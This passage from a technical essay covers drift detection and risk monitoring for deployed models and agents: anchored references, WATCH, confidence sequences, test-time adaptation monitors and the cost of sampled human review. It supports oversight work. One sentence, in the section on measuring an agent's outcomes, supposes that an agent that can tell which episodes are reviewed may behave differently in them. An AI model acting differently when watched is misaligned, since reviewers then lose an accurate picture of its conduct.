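These studies tested sudden shifts that then stayed the same size. The simulator Capizzi and Masarotto published with their method also produces only a single step. The table therefore applies the rules to the climb from section 5, where the mean rises by 0.002 standard deviations per reading and the threshold is 3. The charts begin with 50 readings. The calculation uses average values and treats the starting estimates as exact.

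| Rule | Updates stop | Reference at that point | Half of readings raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | – | 0 | Step 1,500 |
| Delayed, A = 1.5, B = 50 | About step 360 | 0.3 | About step 1,700 |
| Delayed, A = 2, B = 50 | About step 930 | 0.9 | About step 2,150 |
| Update always, average all readings | Never | – | Never |
| Update always, forget at rate 0.02 | Never | – | Never |

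The delayed rules do well here. After a few updates, the average trails so far behind that the squared deviations block any further update. From then on, the chart works like one with a fixed reference. The same happens when the climb is slower. With A = 1.5, updates stop before the world has moved 2 standard deviations, however long that takes.

Averaging all readings without a delay fails because the climb widens the estimated spread. The alarm rate peaks at about 0.7% near step 1,200 and then falls almost to zero. Over 5,000 steps, the chart raises about 15 alarms, only slightly more than it would if the world did not change. By the end, its average is about 5 and its standard deviation about 3, so it accepts any reading between roughly −4 and 14.

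The delayed rules work because of their long memory as well as their caution. Suppose that each permitted update re-fitted the reference to only the readings since the last update, as a detector might do in an open world. In a climb of 0.0002 per reading, the rule with A = 1.5 would allow an update about every 100 readings, and the reference would never trail by more than about 0.03 standard deviations, so the climb could continue undetected indefinitely. Caution slows the absorption of faster changes, but a change this slow produces no evidence that would block an update.

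Long memory does not fully solve the problem either. If the climb pauses at a level that still permits updates, the average gradually catches up, although each pause must be longer than the last to have the same effect. A reference that averages everything since the start also adapts poorly to harmless change, and adapting to such change was the reason for re-fitting.

### An adaptive detector beside a fixed record

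An engineer can adapt to gradual change without hiding it by using two detectors. The first re-fits its reference on recent data and looks for sudden change. The second, called the anchor, keeps a fixed copy of the starting reference and raises an alarm when the re-fitted reference has moved more than a set distance from it.

In the running example, suppose the engineer limits the reference's total movement to 2 standard deviations. The re-fitted reference trails the world by 0.1, so it reaches the limit near step 1,050, when the world has moved 2.1. If the climb is ten times slower, the reference reaches the limit near step 10,050, after the world has moved almost the same distance. The anchor can therefore detect a climb of any speed, provided that the climb goes far enough. It is in effect the cumulative-sum test of section 5 without its allowance.

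Chance has little effect on the anchor. Random error moves the re-fitted reference by about 0.1 standard deviations, which shifts the time of the alarm by about 50 steps. In an unchanging world with independent readings, even a limit of 0.5 would trigger a false alarm only about once in three million steps. The anchor also avoids most of the false alarms from new combinations described in section 2. A robot that keeps entering new rooms raises no alarm as long as rugs, pets and open windows remain about as common as before. For the same reason, it misses a change that affects only how often two features occur together, unless the engineer also records the pair.

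On the wet warehouse floor of section 6, the standard deviation is 0.03, so a limit of 2 gives an early warning once the 14-day average has risen by 0.06. This happens around day 67, when a parcel is still worth about 0.53 to the owner and has more than four months left before it becomes worthless.

The drawback is that harmless drift at the same speed reaches the limit at the same step. If ageing lamps changed the light readings by 0.002 standard deviations at a time, the anchor would also raise an alarm near step 1,050, and the alarm wouldn't show that the lamps don't matter. Section 6's warehouse had 40 drifting quantities, only one of them harmful, so the owner might have to investigate 39 harmless alarms. Raising the limit to 4 would halve the number of alarms from a long, steady drift, but the alarm about the floor would then come around day 127, when a parcel is worth only about 0.29.

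Regular cycles need separate treatment. A reference that forgets at a rate of 0.02 and takes ten readings a second follows the daylight within seconds, so comparing it with the stored record could raise an alarm every morning. The engineer can compare the stored record with an average over a full day, or store a separate record for each hour. Seasons cause the same problem, but an average over a whole year would respond far too slowly for the warehouse floor. A separate record for each season keeps the comparison fast, but she first needs a year of data that she trusts.

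The stored record helps with planning as well as alarms. In section 6, a cautious robot with a re-fitted zero point preferred the path that was slowly turning into lava. If its planner takes the zero point from the anchor instead, the robot chooses the cool detour while the other detector keeps adapting.

### Allowing one kind of change

An anchor on total movement treats all drift alike. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) instead specify in advance which changes a monitor for a predictive model should adapt to and which should raise an alarm. The monitor adapts when the mix of inputs changes mildly, and raises an alarm when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes or when the inputs are very different from earlier ones.

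One of their examples is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital starts seeing more young adults, the model still works, because its training data contained many of them. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, or a new strain hits children especially hard, the model needs retraining.

The method begins with a calibration set of cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. For each new case, it computes the share of calibration cases on which the model made a larger error. If nothing has changed, this share (a p-value) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A program then bets against that assumption, starting with a stake of 1. A full bet on low p-values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise it to 111. If nothing has changed, the chance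 that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a stake of 100 is a good reason to raise an alarm.

A second bettor examines only the inputs. When its stake passes a threshold, the method starts to adapt by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the recent inputs. If the patients are now younger, the young calibration cases count for more. From then on, the calibration set stays frozen and only the weights change. The two bettors together also suggest a cause:

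| Input bettor | Main bettor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change of inputs, which the weights can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change of inputs too large for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in what the inputs imply |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data in which the mix of patients changed harmlessly after 500 of 3,000 cases. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard version without weights raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH did not and still covered the true outcome about 90% of the time, as intended. The weights did not slow the detection of harmful changes. When the researchers changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, WATCH needed 116 cases on average to detect it and the standard version needed 115. On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms but missed slightly more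 of the changes that should have triggered one.

The frozen calibration set limits how far the detector can adapt from its starting point. Suppose the set contains 1,000 readings from the running example's starting distribution, and the world has since moved by x standard deviations. With ideal weights, the set is then equivalent to about 1,000 × e^(−x²) ordinary readings, which is 368 after a movement of 1, 18 after 2, and 2 after 2.5. By about step 1,250, therefore, almost no comparable readings remain for the weights to use. WATCH is designed to lower its p-values when this happens, so an alarm should follow soon after.

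The paper's experiments don't test whether this happens under slow drift, because every change in them starts at a single point. The theory also assumes that the inputs settle into one new distribution, but inputs that climb steadily never settle. The guarantee on false alarms holds for the practical version only if the calibration set is large enough to describe the starting errors accurately. Prinster and colleagues also recently corrected the underlying theorem, which had lacked a necessary assumption.

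The main bettor also needs the true outcome of every case, which an agent rarely has, and the input bettor alone cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. The agent's designer can still borrow the idea of naming the permitted changes beforehand. She might let the reference follow brightness and background colour freely while the anchor limits its other changes. This removes many of the alarms caused by harmless changes, but it relies on her judgement that brightness will never matter.

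### Logging, approving and freezing

The easiest safeguard is to log the old and new values of the reference at every re-fit. In the running example, a detector that logged its reference every 500 steps would have recorded ten increases in a row after 5,000 steps. If increases and decreases were equally likely, this would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. The log also shows how far the reference has moved in total, as long as it keeps the first entry. Like ADWIN's alarms in section 5, the log helps only if somebody reads it.

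An engineer can also require a person's approval for large re-fits. The size limit must then apply to the total movement since the last approval, because no single re-fit in a slow drift is large. In the warehouse, the reference moves by 0.001 a day. A limit of 0.03 (one standard deviation) on each re-fit would never trigger a request to the owner, but the same limit on the total would trigger one about every 30 days, so she would receive six before the parcels become worthless on day 200.

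Even then she could approve all six. Each request shows a floor only three percentage points wetter than the one she last accepted, and by the sixth a parcel is worth just 0.05. She would absorb the drift in steps of 0.03, much as the software did in steps of 0.001. A request should therefore show the original state next to the current one, because "from 5% wet to 23% wet" is much harder to approve without thinking than "from 20% to 23%".

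The 2019 simulations by Huberts and colleagues support asking a person, since updating did almost no damage when the operator found the cause of each alarm and removed the affected data. But the simulated operator never made a mistake. A real operator has to judge whether a change matters, sometimes without knowing its cause, and may stop looking carefully after dozens of requests about harmless changes.

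The engineer can also freeze the reference for the features that the reward depends on and re-fit the others. This limits false alarms to a short list of features, but it would miss the water in the warehouse, because the reward there counts only parcels. It is better to freeze the conditions the designer took for granted when she wrote the reward, such as a dry floor and goods that can stand some damp. For the floor, this moves the likely alarm from day 67, when the anchor would raise it, to day 42, as in section 6. Such a list takes little effort to write, but it covers only the assumptions she can name.

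If a neural network produces the features and continues to train, the same number can mean something different a month later, so new features can't be meaningfully compared with the stored ones. The engineer should keep a copy of the original network or store raw observations that she can process again. The random-network detector of section 4 could use two predictors, one that trains on new data and one that stays as it was at deployment. To avoid an alarm at every new state, she can track the second predictor's average score over many thousands of states and investigate when it has moved too far.

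## Checking outcomes against a standard that stays fixed

Every repair in the last section measures how far the world has moved, and someone must then decide whether the movement matters. An engineer can instead measure outcomes and raise an alarm when they become worse than a level she set beforehand. Large but harmless changes then don't trigger the alarm, but changes that spoil the outcomes do, even if every state looks familiar.

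The two measurements can disagree badly. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on three altered sets, in which the digits were blurred, overlaid with a zigzag line, or shifted in a random direction. A novelty detector could reasonably flag all three. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten percentage points the researchers had chosen to tolerate, though a person would probably find those the easiest to read.

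### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas give every case a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss, and the running risk at step t is its average over steps 1 to t. Their test decides between two hypotheses:

no harm: at every step, running risk ≤ original risk + tolerance

harm: at some step, running risk > original risk + tolerance

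Nobody knows these risks exactly, so the test works with bounds.

1. Before deployment, the engineer measures the loss on labelled cases from the original conditions. She computes an upper bound U that the original risk is unlikely to exceed. With 1,000 cases, U lay about 0.025 above the measured risk in their simulations.
2. After each new labelled case, a program computes a lower bound L(t) on the running risk.
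3. The program raises an alarm when L(t) > U + tolerance.

If the original error rate measured 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm line lies at 17.5% and never moves.

An ordinary statistical bound on L(t) is unsuitable for repeated checks. A 90% bound is wrong 10% of the time at any single check, but if an engineer recomputes it after every case, the probability that it is wrong at least once keeps rising. A confidence sequence is a series of slightly wider bounds that all hold simultaneously with a chosen probability. It keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a limit δ, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but it does not restrict how the world drifts.

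Podkopaev and Ramdas also examined the kind of betting test that Prinster and colleagues built on, which gathers evidence of any change in the data. They tried it on two slow drifts in the share of one class, which was 25% in the classifier's original data. A rise from 10% to 45% did little harm, while a rise from 50% to 85% did a lot. The betting test behaved much the same on both and often detected neither, even though they had built its scores from the true labels. They warn that its evidence can also shrink after a while, as the shifted data become the "new normal". A limit based on the original risk does not absorb drift in this way.

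The free software library MAPIE includes this kind of monitoring. The main drawback, noted in its documentation, is that the user must supply at least some labels.

### Monitoring a model that keeps adapting

In test-time adaptation, a classifier keeps updating its own parameters on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. This can keep it accurate for longer, but, as with re-fitting, nobody checks where the updates lead. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, let the model adapt but keep the standard fixed. They average the losses of the updated versions, each on the data from its own step, and compare this average with the original model's risk on the original data plus a tolerance.

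Since there are no labels in use, they substitute the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives its favourite answer. They flag a case when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they choose on 1,000 labelled cases from the original data so that it separates wrong answers from right ones as well as possible. For error rates, they then prove that

running error rate ≥ share of cases flagged in use − share of original cases flagged although correct

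Suppose the original model got 10% of its answers wrong, and the threshold flagged 12% of the original cases, half of which the model had answered correctly. False flags then made up 6% of the original cases. If the threshold flags 30% of cases in use, at least 24% of the answers are wrong, well above a limit of 15%. The actual alarm also allows for chance, as before.

The threshold has to change with the model. One popular adaptation method, TENT, trains the model to give more confident answers, so a threshold set on the first day would flag fewer and fewer cases whether or not the answers were right. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues run the new version on the same 1,000 labelled cases and choose the threshold again. The self-adjusting threshold in section 4 followed its own alarm rate, whereas this one is chosen using known right answers that stay the same after every update.

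The proof rests on an assumption about the deployed model:

share flagged although correct, in use ≤ the same share on the original data + share of errors left unflagged, in use

Checking this assumption requires labels from the new conditions, which are missing. If the assumption fails, the monitor can raise false alarms. Suppose new lighting lowers the model's confidence. Out of every 100 cases, the threshold flags 20, of which the model got 18 right, and it misses 3 other errors. The real error rate is 5%, but the formula gives at least 14%.

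The assumption doesn't protect against missed alarms, because confident mistakes only make it easier to satisfy. If the real error rate rises to 30% but the threshold still flags 12% of cases, the formula gives a lower bound of 6%, which is correct but too low to reveal the increase. An agent whose designed reward has become wrong may be in this position, since nothing makes it less certain of its actions.

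Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods (TENT, SAR, SHOT and CoTTA) with a tolerance of 5 points and an allowed false-alarm probability of 20%. They repeated each test 20 times.

| Images | What changed | Result for all four methods |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Nothing | No alarm |
| ImageNet photographs | Heavy noise from the start | Alarm in under 25 steps, or 800 images |
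| School yearbook portraits | Trained on 1930–1969, used on 1970–2013 | Alarm |
| Satellite images of land use | Trained on 2002–2014, used on 2015–2017 | No alarm; errors rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance |

In another test, the noise increased step by step. TENT delayed the point at which the error rate passed the limit, and the alarm without labels then came a little later than one that used them. A cruder monitor that treated uncertainty as the loss did much worse, raising a false alarm on unchanged images and no alarm on the portraits. A check against labels showed that the assumption held almost everywhere, except at some early steps and for a model that did not adapt under heavy noise.

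That last exception may matter, because the label-free monitor has missed a slow drift. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, ran it on an image classifier under slowly increasing noise. The classifier's risk passed the limit at step 600. A monitor with one labelled image per step raised an alarm at about step 800, but the label-free monitor never did. Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and their model did not adapt, a case Schirmer and colleagues had left to future work.

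The substitute for labels also has to suit the adaptation method. Schirmer and colleagues could see from the labels that uncertainty hardly separated right from wrong answers for two methods that change only the model's last layer. They had to replace it with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class's typical features.

### Adaptation collapse

An adapting model can also fail when the world barely changes. A model that learns from its own predictions can become more confident by giving the same few answers to everything. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) defines this collapse as the point after which the model almost never predicts certain classes that still occur. The paper recommends running a model through the same series of conditions several times and comparing its errors each time, because a single pass can miss a gradual decline.

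Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made a model collapse by running TENT on slightly noisy images with a very high learning rate. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. After a few updates the model put every image in one class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. The monitor could easily have missed the collapse, since it relies on the uncertainty of the failing model. The fixed set of 1,000 labelled cases probably prevented this. A collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong, so the best threshold flags practically everything.

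Without such a set, collapse is hard to recognise. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that a run of identical answers may mean that the model has collapsed or that most of the inputs belong to one class. It proposes resetting the model when its answers become too unevenly spread across classes, and reports that even unnecessary resets helped. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a method that periodically has the current model classify a stored bank of items and resets if too many of them end up in the same class.

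*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) comes closest to addressing the choice between fixed and re-fitted references. In many adaptation methods, the model learns from a "teacher", a copy of itself that follows its changes slowly by exponential forgetting. On long streams, a teacher with fixed weights prevented collapse where the slowly changing one did not, and the adapting model still became better than its fixed teacher.

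### The weight of a long healthy past

The running average has a weakness of its own. Suppose the risk is 0.10 for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 0.20, with an alarm level of 0.15. The average passes the level only when the bad steps equal the good ones in number, after another 10,000 steps. In general,

delay = healthy steps × (level − old risk) / (new risk − level)

A jump to 0.50 takes about 1,400 steps to show, and a rise to 0.16 takes 50,000. The lower bound L(t) passes the level even later. A system that has worked well for years can therefore work badly for a long time before this alarm goes off.

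A steady climb in risk from the first day is less of a problem. If the risk starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.001 a day, it passes 0.15 on day 50, and the running average passes 0.15 on day 100. With a steady climb, the average always passes the limit eventually, but a re-fitted detector's score may never pass its threshold.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead, with the kind of betting described in section 7. After each case, their program multiplies its stake by

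1 + λ × (loss − level)

where λ, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier cases. An alarm at a stake of 1/δ again keeps the false-alarm probability to at most δ. Unlike the running-risk test, this one does not require independent cases.

It doesn't automatically fix the example, though. They set λ from the average of past losses and bet nothing while that average is below the level. If the average covers the whole history, the program still places its first real bet after the same 10,000 steps. Their theory also gives longer delays for later changes. They therefore use only a recent window of cases, such as the last 50, which speeds up detection but increases the risk of false alarms. In one test, on recordings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out, the monitor eventually ruled out every setting of the predictor. A recent window is much safer here than in section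 5, because the program compares it with a fixed level and never with an earlier window.

The other solution is to begin a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does, a construction that Podkopaev and Ramdas take from older work on change detection. The test that starts with the jump has no healthy past to overcome. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate delay for a test that faces a constant harmful risk p from its first step:

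cases until alarm ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ × gap − (−ln(1 − λ) − λ) × p(1 − p))

Here the gap is p minus the alarm level, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. For p = 0.20, an alarm level of 0.15, δ = 0.0001 and the best λ (0.24), this gives about 1,400 cases instead of more than 10,000.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. Many overlapping tests will eventually raise a false alarm, and the only guarantee is that the first one takes at least 1/δ steps on average, here 10,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and finds that the expected detection delay falls as the harm grows.

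### What to measure for an agent

A monitor has to measure an agent's outcomes by something other than the designed reward, because that reward is itself in doubt. On the wet warehouse floor of section 6, a monitor that used the designed reward would have registered no loss, however sound its statistics.

A person can review a sample of episodes. The sample must be random, and the agent must not be able to tell which episodes the reviewer will pick, or it may behave differently in those. The reviewer also has to look where the harm appears. Video of the robot crossing the floor would not show soaked boxes, so someone would have to open them.

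A reviewer's standard can drift too, just as the owner in section 7 could approve a long series of small re-fits. A simple way to catch this is to include in each batch some old episodes that the owner graded at the start. If the reviewer's grades for those episodes change, the reviewer's standard has moved.

In some jobs, the correct labels become available without extra labelling work, but late. A lender learns after months whether a borrower repays, and a warehouse learns about damage when customers return the goods. The monitoring methods still work with delayed labels, but the alarm is delayed by at least as long. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes tests of this kind for systems that make risk decisions, and remarks that earlier work had not used them to judge evidence for governance. Delayed labels are often incomplete as well. A lender never finds out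 whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and some customers throw away a damaged parcel without complaining.

The owner can also keep a second automatic measure that the agent never trains on, such as the share of parcels that customers return. The stronger grader of Yang and colleagues in section 6 was a measure of this kind. The owner has to avoid using the measure in any decision about the agent. If she tries 20 versions of the robot and keeps the one with the fewest returns, she has optimised for low returns, and the measure begins to lose its independence.

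### The price of reviewing 1% of episodes

If an agent completes 1,000 episodes a day and a person reviews a random 1% of them at five minutes each, the reviews take 50 minutes a day, or about 300 hours a year. The owner also needs a baseline before deployment, and reviewing 1,000 episodes for it takes 83 hours. If 10% of those episodes turn out badly, adding a tolerance of 0.025 to an upper bound of 0.125 on the rate of bad outcomes gives an alarm level of 0.15.

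The table uses the formula of Zhang and colleagues, with a new test at every review and δ = 0.001, so that the first false alarm comes after at least 100 days on average. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, that episodes are independent, and that λ suits the size of the change. A real monitor would be somewhat slower, and the last row is only a rough estimate.

| Bad episodes after the change | Reviews until alarm | Delay, 1% reviewed | Delay, 10% reviewed | Extra bad episodes before the alarm, 1% reviewed |
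|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5,300 | 530 days | 53 days | 37,000 |
| 20% | 1,060 | 106 days | 11 days | 11,000 |
| 30% | 190 | 19 days | 2 days | 3,800 |
| 50% | 53 | 5 days | half a day | 2,100 |

An alarm takes the same number of reviews whatever share the owner checks, so checking more each day raises the alarm sooner. Checking 10% takes over eight hours a day. Mild failures do more total damage than severe ones because they last much longer.

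If the share of bad episodes instead climbs from 10% by 0.1 percentage points a day, it passes the level on day 50, and by the same formula the alarm comes around day 150, when 25% of episodes are bad. If the climb is ten times slower, the alarm comes around day 925, at 19%. A slower climb takes longer to detect, but the share of bad episodes is lower when the alarm comes, and any steady climb past the level eventually triggers it.

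Sampled review can reveal that ordinary failures have become more common, but it is too slow for rare, severe ones. If one episode in 10,000 ends in a fire, there is a fire every ten days, and a 1% sample contains one about every 1,000 days. For these failures, the owner needs something that covers every episode, such as a smoke alarm.

A cheap automatic judge can stretch the reviews a little. The method of Zhang and colleagues has a second model judge many unreviewed cases and uses the reviewed ones to correct its bias:

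estimated risk = judge's rate on unreviewed cases + (true rate − judge's rate) on reviewed cases

If the judge finds 4% bad in both groups and the reviewer finds 20%, the estimate is 20%, so a poor judge does not distort the result. One test used a language model that answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. The model's risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and step 530 with human labels alone. On the noisy images, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800. A better judge helps more, but a judge whose verdicts have little to do with the truth can slow detection, because the correction adds noise.

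If an anchored detector shows that the world has changed a lot, the owner can also raise the share of episodes reviewed to 10% for two weeks. The resulting 1,400 reviews take about 117 hours and are enough, on average, to detect a rise to 20% bad episodes. Because the reviewer checks outcomes, the same reviews cover every quantity that drifted in the meantime, including those nobody thought to measure.
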